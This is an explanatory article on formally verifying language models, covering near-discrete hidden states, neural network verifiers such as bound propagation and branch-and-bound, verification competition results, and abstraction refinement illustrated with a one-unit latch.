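# Near-discrete internal states and the formal verification of language models

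## What does it mean to verify a language model, and what is a near-discrete state?

Formal verification means proving, by mathematics or exhaustive computation, that a system meets a stated requirement on every input in a declared set. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the idea to Alan Turing, who proved in 1949 that a small routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. Turing split the routine into single instructions, proved a fact about each, and combined those facts into a proof about the whole routine, an approach that proofs about programs still mostly follow.

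A language model is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Proofs about it require a lot of computation because, between input and output, the model uses long vectors of continuous numbers, and a proof has to account for every value those numbers could take. One proposal for reducing that computation builds on the fact that the internal states of some trained networks cluster into tight groups, so the network behaves almost like a machine with a small number of states. If language models behaved like that, or if developers could train them to, a proof might only have to deal with the groups.

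### Proof and testing

Turing could prove his routine correct because "factorial" has a definition. Nobody has a definition of a correct translation, and Albarghouthi points out that this is why people train networks for such tasks in the first place. Verification of a neural network therefore aims lower, at particular properties the network should have or lack. A specification is the precise statement of such a property, including the inputs it covers. Here is a simple one for a language model:

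> For every prompt in set D, the next token is not in set T.

D might contain every sequence of up to 1,000 tokens that begins with a certain instruction, and T might be a list of slurs. Because the model outputs only probabilities, "the next token" here means the most probable one. The specification can cover whole responses, because a model writes by appending its chosen token to the prompt and running again. With this choice of D, the lengthened prompt stays in D until it exceeds 1,000 tokens, so a proof about the next token for every prompt in D applies to everything the model writes up to that limit.

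A word list does not capture harm in general, because a model can insult someone without using any word on it. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that any guarantee covers only the checkable property chosen to stand in for it.

Testing means running the model on some prompts from D and checking the outputs. If 10,000 random prompts all pass, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 for prompts from the same source. But an attacker doesn't pick prompts at random and needs only one that fails. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that sees only the model's answers needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the size of D, because any prompt it skips might be the one that fails. A proof that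 takes less work has to use what is inside the model.

A verifier is the program that attempts the proof. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists three answers it can return: "holds", "violated" and "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never reports a false requirement as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case with a proof or a counterexample. Usage varies a little, and *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Running the model on every prompt in D is both sound and complete, but it would take impractically long for any interesting D. Many practical methods are sound but incomplete, including bound propagation, which computes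 layer by layer a range that must contain each value in the network.

These methods were developed on much smaller networks, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as not readily applicable to large language models. Wadhwa and colleagues can prove bounds for such models one prompt at a time. Their verifier explores the possible responses to a prompt, starting with the most probable, and keeps two running totals, the probability of the responses that have passed a check and the probability of those that have failed it. The first total is a lower bound on the chance of an acceptable response, and one minus the second is an upper bound. Both bounds are valid whenever the search stops, and the method ran on five open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. To go beyond single prompts, they return to sampling. For every task and model, they find with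 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of the adversarial contexts in their test distribution are risky. The specification above covers all prompts, so a proof about all responses to a given prompt is not enough to establish it.

### What a network carries from one token to the next

A hidden state is the vector of numbers a network holds at a given point of its computation. Recurrent networks, the older design for text, have the simplest kind. A recurrent network starts from a fixed vector $h_0$ and, on reading token $w_i$, computes a new vector from the old one and the token:

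$$h_i = g(h_{i-1}, w_i)$$

A recurrent network stores what it retains of the text in a vector of fixed size, whether it has read ten tokens or ten thousand, and the earlier text affects its later behaviour only through this vector. In this respect it resembles a finite automaton, a machine that moves from state to state as it reads symbols, except that the automaton has finitely many states while the network's state varies continuously.

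A transformer, the design behind most large language models, keeps more. In each layer, every token gets three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far and takes an average of their values, weighted by how well they match:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, e^{q_n \cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_n \cdot k_j}}$$

This operation, called attention, uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so they must be stored, and the store grows with every token. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) therefore describe a transformer in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* as a recurrent network whose state has no size limit. They also found that models often work well with only part of the store. When they discarded the least-attended tokens until an eighth of the store remained, the models predicted the text of books almost as well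 as before, but answering questions about research papers required about half of the store.

A second running quantity builds up over the layers at a single token position. The token enters as a vector, and each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

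"The state of a transformer" can therefore mean either a residual-stream vector or the full set of stored keys and values. A residual-stream vector has a fixed size and is convenient to study, but it doesn't determine what the model will do at the next token, because attention also uses the stored keys and values of all the other tokens. The full set does determine this, but has no fixed size. In recurrent networks, a single state has a fixed size and determines what the model does next. Recurrence is in use again, and *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026) presents fast code for layers that fold all keys and values into one matrix of constant size, with the limitation that this memory "can only hold so much".

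### A deployed model is already finite

In one sense, any model running on a computer already has discrete states, because its numbers have finitely many digits and its context window, the number of tokens it can take in at once, is limited. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) notes in a footnote that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, becomes a finite-state machine if its tape is finite. Viriyasuthee (2026) proves in *Computability of Agentic Systems* that a language model with a finite context and a deterministic choice of token is likewise equivalent to a finite-state machine.

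*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a state machine with probabilities on its transitions. Each possible sequence of tokens in the context window is a state. Adding a token leads to the next state, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. A toy model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, few enough that the paper prints the whole table of transitions and a person could verify the model by hand.

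A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{1{,}000}$, or about $10^{4{,}699}$, different prompts of 1,000 tokens. Including all shorter prompts adds only 0.002 percent. A computer checking a billion billion prompts a second for ten billion years would check about $3 \times 10^{35}$. For GPT-3, whose context window is about twice as long as these prompts, Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible transitions near $10^{9{,}632}$.

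Most of those prompts are gibberish, but excluding them still leaves too many to check one by one. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of valid contexts of length K as proportional to $T b^{K-1}$, where T is the size of the vocabulary and b is the number of tokens that can sensibly follow a given one. Even with b = 2, which is surely too low for English, there are about $10^{305}$ valid contexts of 1,000 tokens. A safety proof would have to cover gibberish anyway, since attackers will use it if it works.

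Enumerating the model's possible internal values is even less practical than enumerating prompts. At one position in one layer, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values, or about $10^{19{,}728}$. Only a tiny fraction of these ever occur, but nobody has a list of them.

So a verifier needs a small number of states, not just a finite number. If a million states were enough, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give 50 billion transitions to check, which is a large but feasible computation.

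### Three grades of discreteness

Reducing $10^{4{,}699}$ hidden states to a million requires treating many of them as one. Whether this is valid depends on how the states are distributed and how they change, and there are three cases to distinguish.

Hidden states are exactly discrete when only values from a known list can occur. Svete and Cotterell (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, study recurrent networks whose units output either 0 or 1. With n units there are at most $2^n$ hidden states, and they prove that such networks can represent the same probability distributions over strings as deterministic finite automata with probabilities on their transitions. Anything proved about the distribution of a network's equivalent automaton therefore also holds for the network's distribution, and vice versa. The list of states can still be very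 long, since twenty units allow about a million states and a thousand units about $10^{301}$.

Near-discrete states fall into tight groups with gaps between them. The members of a group lead to nearly the same outputs, and each input sends all of them to the same next group. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, produced such states in recurrent networks of 20 units by adding noise during training, which pushed the active units close to −1 or +1. The states formed 8 clusters on one simple formal language and 14 on the task of adding numbers in base 4. From any point they tried in a cluster, a given symbol led to the same next cluster. When they moved the state out of its cluster with random noise, it returned within a few steps. The networks had trained on strings of at most 100 symbols and made no errors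 on strings of a million. These are measurements on sampled points, and a proof would have to establish the same facts for every point in each cluster.

The value of such facts is easiest to see with parity, another of the languages they used, where the network must accept strings with an even number of a's. Suppose the hidden states form two groups, Even and Odd, and someone proves that reading "a" takes every state in Even into Odd and every state in Odd into Even, while reading "b" leaves each state in its own group. Suppose also that the starting state is in Even, and that the network accepts from every state in Even and rejects from every state in Odd. By induction, these seven facts prove that the network classifies strings of every length correctly, even if the individual hidden states vary within their groups.

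States are merely clustered when the points gather but nobody knows where they go next. On a scatter plot, this can look the same as the near-discrete case. In *Fool's Gold*, an early critique of attempts to extract automata from recurrent networks, Kolen starts from the automata-theory definition that two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for all future inputs. Kolen then ran a network of three recurrent units from a thousand starting points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, the points lay on both sides of the boundary between two outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region the network visits. An automaton that treats the ball as one state is therefore wrong within seven steps, and using a smaller ball only delays the error.

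Extraction methods often meet a milder form of this problem, where two members of a cluster go to different clusters on the same symbol. According to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), a common remedy is to keep the most frequent transition and drop the others. That may be fine for summarizing the network, but it invalidates a proof, because a violation could lie on a dropped transition.

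In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found that transformers have not only clusters but stable regions, parts of activation space where small changes barely alter the model's output, with sharp changes at the borders. They measured the output at the current token, but near-discreteness also requires that the states stay together at the next token.

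### The proposal as five conditions

The hope that near-discrete states could make verification tractable rests on five conditions, and it needs all of them.

1. States group. The hidden states that the model reaches on prompts in D fall into tight groups with gaps between them.
2. Transitions respect the groups. For each group and each token, all members move to the same next group, or at worst to a short known list of groups.
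3. The groups are few enough to explore. A computer can visit every group that some prompt in D leads to.
4. The groups can express the requirement. No group mixes states whose next token is in T with states whose next token is not, and an automaton can recognise which prompts belong to D.
5. The error of treating a group as one state has a provable bound. One way to get it is an over-approximation, a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the network and perhaps more.

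Experiments can test the first condition directly and give a rough idea about the third. The second and fifth conditions are claims about every state in a group, so sampling can refute them but cannot prove them.

The conditions also conflict with each other. If every possible content of the context window is its own group, the transitions are exact, the requirement is easy to state and there is no error to bound, but there are again $10^{4{,}699}$ groups. If all hidden states form a single group, exploring it is trivial, but it mixes states that meet the requirement with states that break it. Splitting a group whose members lead to different groups helps meet the second condition, but it adds groups and so makes the third harder to meet. The proposal needs a grouping coarse enough to search and fine enough to support a proof, and nothing in the definition of a language model guarantees that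 one exists.

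## How do neural network verifiers work, and where do they stop?

Most verifiers look for a counterexample, an input in the declared set on which the network breaks the requirement. If they can show that none exists, the requirement holds. The easiest networks to search consist of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). Once the sign of z is fixed for every unit, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check.

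A very small network is enough to compare the methods. It has one input x between 0 and 1, two units and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

The units cancel, so y is always 0. Suppose the requirement is that y stays below 0.1.

### Encoding the network for a solver

One option is to give the whole network to a general-purpose satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether a list of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. Each ReLU becomes a choice between two cases, either z ≤ 0 and h = 0, or z ≥ 0 and h = z. The weighted sums become equations, and the declared inputs become inequalities. The last condition is that the requirement fails, which here means y ≥ 0.1. The two units give four combinations of choices. All four force y = 0, which contradicts the last condition and proves the requirement.

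A mixed-integer solver, which handles optimisation problems where some variables must be whole numbers, can represent the same choice with a variable a that is either 0 or 1. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities are enough:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l(1-a)$$

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0.

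Both encodings are exact, so apart from rounding errors they give a sound and complete verifier. But the number of possible sign combinations doubles with every unit whose sign is not yet known. Each network in ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has 300 units, so there can be up to 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, combinations. Solvers can skip most of them. When a combination leads to a contradiction, a solver with conflict-driven clause learning records the cause and never again tries a combination that contains it. Still, verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on all of them. The first checks of ten safety properties on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition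 (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

### Bound propagation

Interval propagation, the simplest kind of bound propagation, gives up exactness for speed. It computes only a lower and an upper limit for each value. The upper limit of a weighted sum comes from the upper limits of the inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of the inputs with negative weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0.

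In the example, h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0, 1], so interval propagation bounds y within [−1, 1]. This over-approximation is valid but too loose to prove that y stays below 0.1. The method doesn't track that both units depend on the same x, so it allows for h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 together, which no input produces.

Cutting the input range into n equal pieces gives tighter bounds. If x lies between i/n and (i+1)/n, so do both units, and y lies in [−1/n, 1/n]. Eleven pieces are enough to prove the requirement. With d inputs, however, cutting each range into n pieces produces n<sup>d</sup> boxes. A small greyscale image of a digit has 784 pixels, so cutting each pixel's range in two gives 2<sup>784</sup> boxes, or about 10<sup>236</sup>.

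Linear bound propagation keeps more information. For each value in the network, it computes a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the input. Since x is never negative in the example, both units equal x, and the method finds y = x − x = 0 without any cutting.

It gets harder when z can have either sign. Let x range from −1 to 1 instead. The ReLU now bends in the middle of the range, and no single line fits it, so the verifier encloses it between two:

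$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (x+1)/2. For an upper bound on y, the verifier takes the upper line for h₁ and the lower line for h₂, which gives y ≤ (x+1)/2 − αx. If α is 0 or 1, the right-hand side has a maximum of 1 over the range, which is no better than the bound from intervals. If α is 1/2, it equals 1/2 everywhere. The lower bound is −1/2 by the same argument, so y lies in [−1/2, 1/2].

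The CROWN family of verifiers uses such lines. One of them, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, much as developers train a network, and runs on the same graphics processors. Several other tools use zonotopes, which describe each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise variables. Zonotopes also record when two values depend on the same input.

### Branch-and-bound

Even the best slope gives a bound of 1/2, but the requirement is 0.1. Splitting the range at x = 0 solves this. Both units output 0 when x is negative and x when it is positive, and y is exactly 0 in each case. Two cases are enough because both units change behavior only at x = 0.

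Branch-and-bound automates this. The verifier computes bounds for the whole input set and stops if they prove the requirement. If it finds an input that violates the requirement, it reports that input. Otherwise it splits the problem in two and repeats the process on each part, dropping any part whose bounds prove the requirement. It can split on the range of an input or on the sign of one unit's z. When every sign is fixed, the network is linear, so for any ReLU network the procedure eventually proves the requirement or finds a violation, although the number of cases can double with each split.

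Splitting inputs works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and badly for photographs, which have many more. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small networks and units on larger ReLU networks. α,β-CROWN passes the conditions from each split back into the bound computation, so every split also tightens the bounding lines elsewhere in the network.

### What the tools solved in 2025

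The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The figures here are from 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the next edition, held in Lisbon in July 2026.

Eight teams entered the 2025 competition and one withdrew. The regular track used the 16 benchmarks that at least half of the participants had voted for, and an extended track used 9 others. A benchmark is a set of instances, each consisting of a network, a requirement and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers then scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100.

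α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 of 1,600 possible points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on one design, linear bound propagation on graphics processors inside branch-and-bound. The winner's results on seven of the benchmarks show what this design can handle:

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Inputs | Instances solved |
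|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | aircraft turn advice | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| cGAN | image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 | image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| VGG16 | image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
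| ViT | image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

ACAS Xu, which once took days, now has a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and three tools solved all of it.

The table also shows that parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner solved every instance for VGG16 but only five eighths of those for transformers less than a thousandth of its size. The choice of instances partly explains this. Some of the VGG16 requirements let only a single pixel change, whereas the ViT benchmark's designers removed every instance that a plain CROWN-like method could prove easily. They also made the transformers "relatively shallow and narrow", with two or three layers and three attention heads, because they expected full-sized ones to be too hard to verify.

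A sound method can still have an unsound implementation. In one benchmark, every instance had a hidden counterexample, so any reported proof was wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of the requirements as proved and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, reported 18. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) instead describes networks, some with softmax attention, that are built to be robust and proved so on paper. If a verifier answers "unknown" on one of these, it has failed to prove a requirement that holds.

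### What transformers add

In an ordinary layer, the network multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights. In attention it multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the input. Shi and colleagues dealt with this in 2020, in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, by enclosing each product between two planes. If q lies between $q_L$ and $q_U$, and k between $k_L$ and $k_U$, then $(q - q_L)(k_U - k)$ cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives an upper plane:

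$$qk \;\le\; k_U\, q + q_L\, k - q_L k_U$$

If both numbers range from −1 to 1, the plane has height 1 at q = k = 0, where the true product is 0. An attention score is the sum of many such products, so the errors add up too. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, each head sums 64 products per score.

The product $(q_U - q)(k - k_L)$ gives a second upper plane in the same way. Any weighted average of the two planes is also a valid bound, so Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, search for the best weights as α-CROWN searches for slopes. They tested the idea on models that label reviews as positive or negative: transformers of one to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact model with four. In each task, the vector of one word could move within some radius, and the goal was to find the largest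 radius at which the label provably stays the same. The new bounds were about as good as those of 2020 with one layer, but with six layers they gave provable radii up to 3.6 times as large. The benefit probably grows with depth because each layer starts from ranges that the layers before it have already widened.

Attention then applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each weight depends on all the scores, so a verifier loses precision if it bounds the weights one at a time. Several groups worked on tighter softmax bounds after 2020, and *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solved one version of the problem exactly. Given a range for each score and a fixed number for each token, it finds the smallest possible weighted average of those numbers. This minimum always occurs when the tokens with the smallest numbers have their highest allowed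 scores and the rest have their lowest. Once the tokens are sorted by their numbers, only the cutoff between the two groups is unknown, so K tokens leave K + 1 candidates to try.

They tested this on small attention models that classify handwritten digits, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.03. The share of images with a proof that the model's answer stays the same rose from 20.3 to 77.8 percent for telling 0 from 1, and from 0.1 to 1.2 percent for all ten digits. Some proofs may have failed because the model does change its answer, but a failed proof alone doesn't show whether it does.

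Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, argues that transformers are so hard to verify because attention multiplies queries by keys. If the query is fixed, Ataei can compute the worst case of an attention head exactly and efficiently, softmax included. If the query varies too, and each vector can lie anywhere in a box, the problem is NP-hard with only two tokens. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi attribute the difficulty to softmax instead, but Ataei seems to be right. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's bounds are still loose after they solve softmax exactly, and the first reason they list is that they treat the scores as independent, although all of them depend on the same query.

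Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by the spread of its own entries, causes another large loss of precision. When a vector in GPT-2 small can move within a ball, a method that bounds each coordinate separately overestimates the second-order change in the variance by a factor of 767, one less than the number of coordinates. Most of this work avoids the problem. Liu and colleagues verify transformers whose normalisation leaves out the variance, the ViT benchmark uses a simpler normalisation, and Ataei perturbs the vectors after normalisation.

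The last difficulty is that a word can't change slightly, the way a pixel can get slightly brighter. Verifiers for text therefore usually let a word's vector move within a small ball, in the hope that the ball contains its synonyms. It may contain none, in which case the proof covers only vectors that no text produces. The alternative is to list the allowed substitutions, but with ten options for each of 20 words, there are 10<sup>20</sup> sentences to cover. For a single attention head, Ataei shows that a verifier can find the exact worst case over such a list without trying every sentence. In a whole model, however, the possible inputs to later layers no longer form a short list.

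The safeNLP benchmark tests verifiers on two small classifiers that take a language model's output as input, and leaves the language model itself out of the proof. One classifier decides whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. The benchmark's developers rephrased each sentence in several ways, used a separate language model to turn the versions into vectors of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around them. The verifier has to prove that a classifier with 128 hidden units gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647. But a counterexample is a point in the box, and it may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs cover every sentence whose vector falls in the box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it.

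### How large a transformer can a verifier handle?

Liu and colleagues verified transformers from input to output, but these had at most six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Ataei certified all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, but did so one head at a time. Each calculation uses a prompt of about 20 tokens and bounds how far the head's output can move in one direction when every vector the head reads can move by a small fraction of its length.

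When the input can change by a fraction of 1 percent, the interval bound overshoots the worst case by 19 times the output's actual range. CROWN overshoots by about twice that range. Ataei's method, which treats all the products in a head together, overshoots by a tenth of that range, but it typically takes 22 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds or less for CROWN. Changes of 1 percent are also very small for text, where replacing a word can replace its whole vector.

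Layers are harder to bound than attention heads. CROWN bounds one operation at a time and adds up the worst cases, even if no single input produces all of them. Interval propagation makes the same mistake with h₁ − h₂. Ataei found that CROWN's bounds on the nonlinear part of single GPT-2 layers were too large by about two orders of magnitude. The nonlinear part is what remains of a layer's effect after subtracting its best linear approximation at the given input. Ataei leaves useful bounds through several layers to future work.

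Some methods give guarantees for much larger language models, but Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi find in their review that these guarantees cover filters placed around the model, statistics over a distribution of prompts, or rules enforced on a record of the model's actions. None of them bounds what the network itself can do in the worst case.

### Local robustness and open-ended text

Nearly all of the transformer proofs above, and most of the image benchmarks, concern local robustness. The verifier takes one input x that the network classifies correctly and a radius ε, and proves that the correct label keeps the highest score for every input in the neighbourhood:

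$$\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon: \quad f_{\text{label}}(x') > f_i(x') \text{ for every other label } i$$

This requirement is convenient because nobody has to define what a cat looks like. It only extends the original image's label to nearby images. Verifiers can prove broader requirements when there are few inputs. One 2025 benchmark tests whether a controller's safety condition holds in every state the system can be in. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 instances, but those systems have two to six state variables.

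The specification from the previous section, that no prompt in D leads to a next token in T, differs from local robustness in which prompts it covers. Unlike D, a neighbourhood of a single prompt does not contain that prompt with another token added, so a proof of local robustness does not cover the second token the model writes.

The other difference is the number of inputs. A hypothetical verifier far better than any of these could take a 1,000-token prompt and prove the requirement for every prompt that differs from it in one token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each proof would cover about 50 million prompts. Covering all prompts of that length would still take at least 10<sup>4,691</sup> proofs.

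## When does grouping internal states give a real guarantee?

Engineers who check computer chips faced the problem of too many states long before anyone tried to verify a neural network. They usually handle it by abstraction, which means sorting the states into groups, building a small model whose states are the groups, and proving the requirement on that model. The proof carries over to the original system only if the small model has enough transitions.

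### Over-approximation

The rule that Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, use for building the small model looks like this when applied to hidden states:

If at least one hidden state in group i moves to group j on input a, the small model has a transition from i to j on a.

The grouped model must include a transition from one group to another if any state in the first group, however untypical, leads to a state in the second. The groups must also cover every possible starting state and every state the network can reach from there. A model that meets these conditions is an over-approximation, because it allows everything the network does and perhaps more.

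Proofs about the small model carry over to the network because every run of the network has a matching path in the small model. For a run with hidden states $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_n$, the rule guarantees a transition from the group of $h_0$ to the group of $h_1$, then to the group of $h_2$, and so on. So if no path in the small model reaches a group containing a state that breaks the requirement, no run of the network reaches such a state. This holds for any $n$, so it covers inputs of every length.

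A property that fails on the small model may still hold for the full system, because the small model can enter a group at one state and leave it from another. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that cycles from red to green to yellow. If green and yellow are grouped as "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself, so the model can stay at "go" forever. The model then violates the requirement that the light always turns red again, even though the real light meets it. This kind of false alarm is called a spurious counterexample.

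Over-approximation also gives a guarantee only for requirements about all runs. If no path in the grouped model leads to a slur, the network never produces one. But a path to a correct answer doesn't prove that the network can produce that answer, because the network may never take that path.

In the most convenient case, all members of a group move to the same next group. The small model is then a finite automaton, and the rule becomes a containment condition for each group $G_i$ and input a, with g as the network's update function:

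$$\{\, g(h, a) : h \in G_i \,\} \subseteq G_j \quad \text{for some } j$$

### One unit that stores one bit

A recurrent network with a single unit is small enough to check by hand. Its state h changes according to

$$h' = \tanh(3h + 6u)$$

where the input u is 1 ("set"), 0 ("hold") or −1 ("reset"). The unit is meant to work as a latch, a circuit that stores one bit. After any sequence of inputs, h should be positive if the last input other than "hold" was "set", and negative if it was "reset". If there has been no such input, h should keep its original sign.

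Take the groups B = [0.9, 1.1] and A = [−1.1, −0.9], and let the starting state lie in one of them. Because tanh is an increasing function, the two ends of a group give the exact range of the next state. Under "hold", for example, B gives 3h between 2.7 and 3.3, so the new state lies between tanh(2.7) ≈ 0.991 and tanh(3.3) ≈ 0.997. There are six pairs of group and input:

| Group | Input | Range of 3h + 6u | Range of the new state | Next group |
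|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | set | 8.7 to 9.3 | just below 1 | B |
| B | hold | 2.7 to 3.3 | 0.991 to 0.997 | B |
| B | reset | −3.3 to −2.7 | −0.997 to −0.991 | A |
| A | set | 2.7 to 3.3 | 0.991 to 0.997 | B |
| A | hold | −3.3 to −2.7 | −0.997 to −0.991 | A |
| A | reset | −9.3 to −8.7 | just above −1 | A |

Every range lies inside a single group, so the containment condition holds and the two-state machine describes the unit correctly for inputs of any length. Six small calculations cover all of the roughly 10<sup>477</sup> input sequences of length 1,000. The states between −0.9 and 0.9 need no group, because the unit never reaches them from A or B.

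The proof also holds if an error moves the state by up to 0.09 after each step. A new state in the upper half then lies between about 0.901 and 1.09, which is still inside B, and the same holds for A with the signs reversed. The errors don't add up over time, because the check for the next step already covers every point in the group. The unit would still work if a computer rounded h to one decimal place after every step, which introduces an error of at most 0.05.

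If the weight is 1 instead of 3, "hold" maps B to the range from tanh(0.9) ≈ 0.72 to tanh(1.1) ≈ 0.80, which is entirely outside B. Lowering the bottom edge of B to any positive value b doesn't help, because tanh(b) is smaller than b, so a state at the new edge would also drop below it.

The unit still works if the arithmetic is exact. A positive state stays positive under "hold" however long it shrinks, so grouping the states by sign alone gives a valid proof. But this proof leaves no margin for error. If an error lowers the state by 0.01 at every step, a stored 1 turns negative within 40 steps. The next section discusses theorems about how such errors limit what a network can remember.

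### Why sampled transitions are not enough

Testing one state from each group doesn't guarantee that the rest of the group makes the same transition. Suppose the weight is 1.5. From h = 1, the centre of B, "hold" leads to tanh(1.5) ≈ 0.905, which is inside B, so an automaton built from this test would stay in B on "hold". But some states in B don't follow that transition. "Hold" takes h = 0.9 to 0.874, which is outside B, and a second "hold" takes the tested run from 0.905 to 0.876, which is also outside.

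The problem in this case is the choice of groups, not the unit. If B runs from 0.8 to 1.1, "hold" maps it to the range from 0.834 to 0.929, and the proof works if A is widened in the same way. With these wider groups, the unit tolerates errors of up to 0.03 per step, a third of what the original unit tolerates.

Testing more states lowers the risk without removing it. In *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) query a neural network on sequences of numbers and learn a small automaton from its answers, with registers that store numbers for later comparison. Their checker can then decide exactly whether any sequence close to a given one gets a different answer from the automaton, even if the two sequences differ in length. But the evidence that the automaton matches the network comes only from samples, so the guarantee for the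 network is, in their words, "statistical rather than absolute".

For a real network, the verifiers from the previous section can check the containment condition. The declared inputs are the members of one group, combined with one input symbol, and the requirement is that the next state lies in a certain group. The verifier may compute a wider range of next states than the true one. This can add transitions that no state follows, and so cause false alarms, but it can't lead the verifier to prove a false requirement.

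Each query covers only one step, but every pair of group and token needs its own query unless the verifier can handle many tokens at once.

### Refinement after a false alarm

When the small model has a counterexample, the verifier must check whether the real system has it too. If it doesn't, some group contains states that should be separate, and the verifier splits that group. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement repeats these steps until the proof succeeds or the verifier finds a real counterexample.

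The latch with weight 3 needs one such repair if the first attempt groups states by sign, into P = [0, 1.1] and N = [−1.1, 0), and allows errors of up to 0.09 per step. Under "hold", the state 0.02 in P moves to about 0.06, and an error can push it to −0.03, which is in N. The small model must therefore include a transition from P to N under "hold". In that model, "set" followed by "hold" can end in N, which is a counterexample because the unit would have lost the stored bit.

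Running the real unit through these two steps shows that the alarm is false. After "set", the state is at least 0.9, whatever it was before, and "hold" keeps it there. P contains both the states near 1 that "set" can produce and the states near 0 that can cross to N. The refinement splits P at 0.9 to separate them. After the split, "set" leads only to the upper part and "hold" keeps the state there, so no run enters the lower part. The same split on the negative side completes the proof, leaving B and A as the two groups in use.

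Clarke and colleagues automate this for finite systems. Their program follows the counterexample from the start, finds the first group at which the real system can't continue along it, and splits that group. They prove that finding the split with the fewest groups is NP-hard, so the program uses a reasonably good one instead. Two existing tools had been unable to verify a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches. The program found a subtle error in the design after three refinements.

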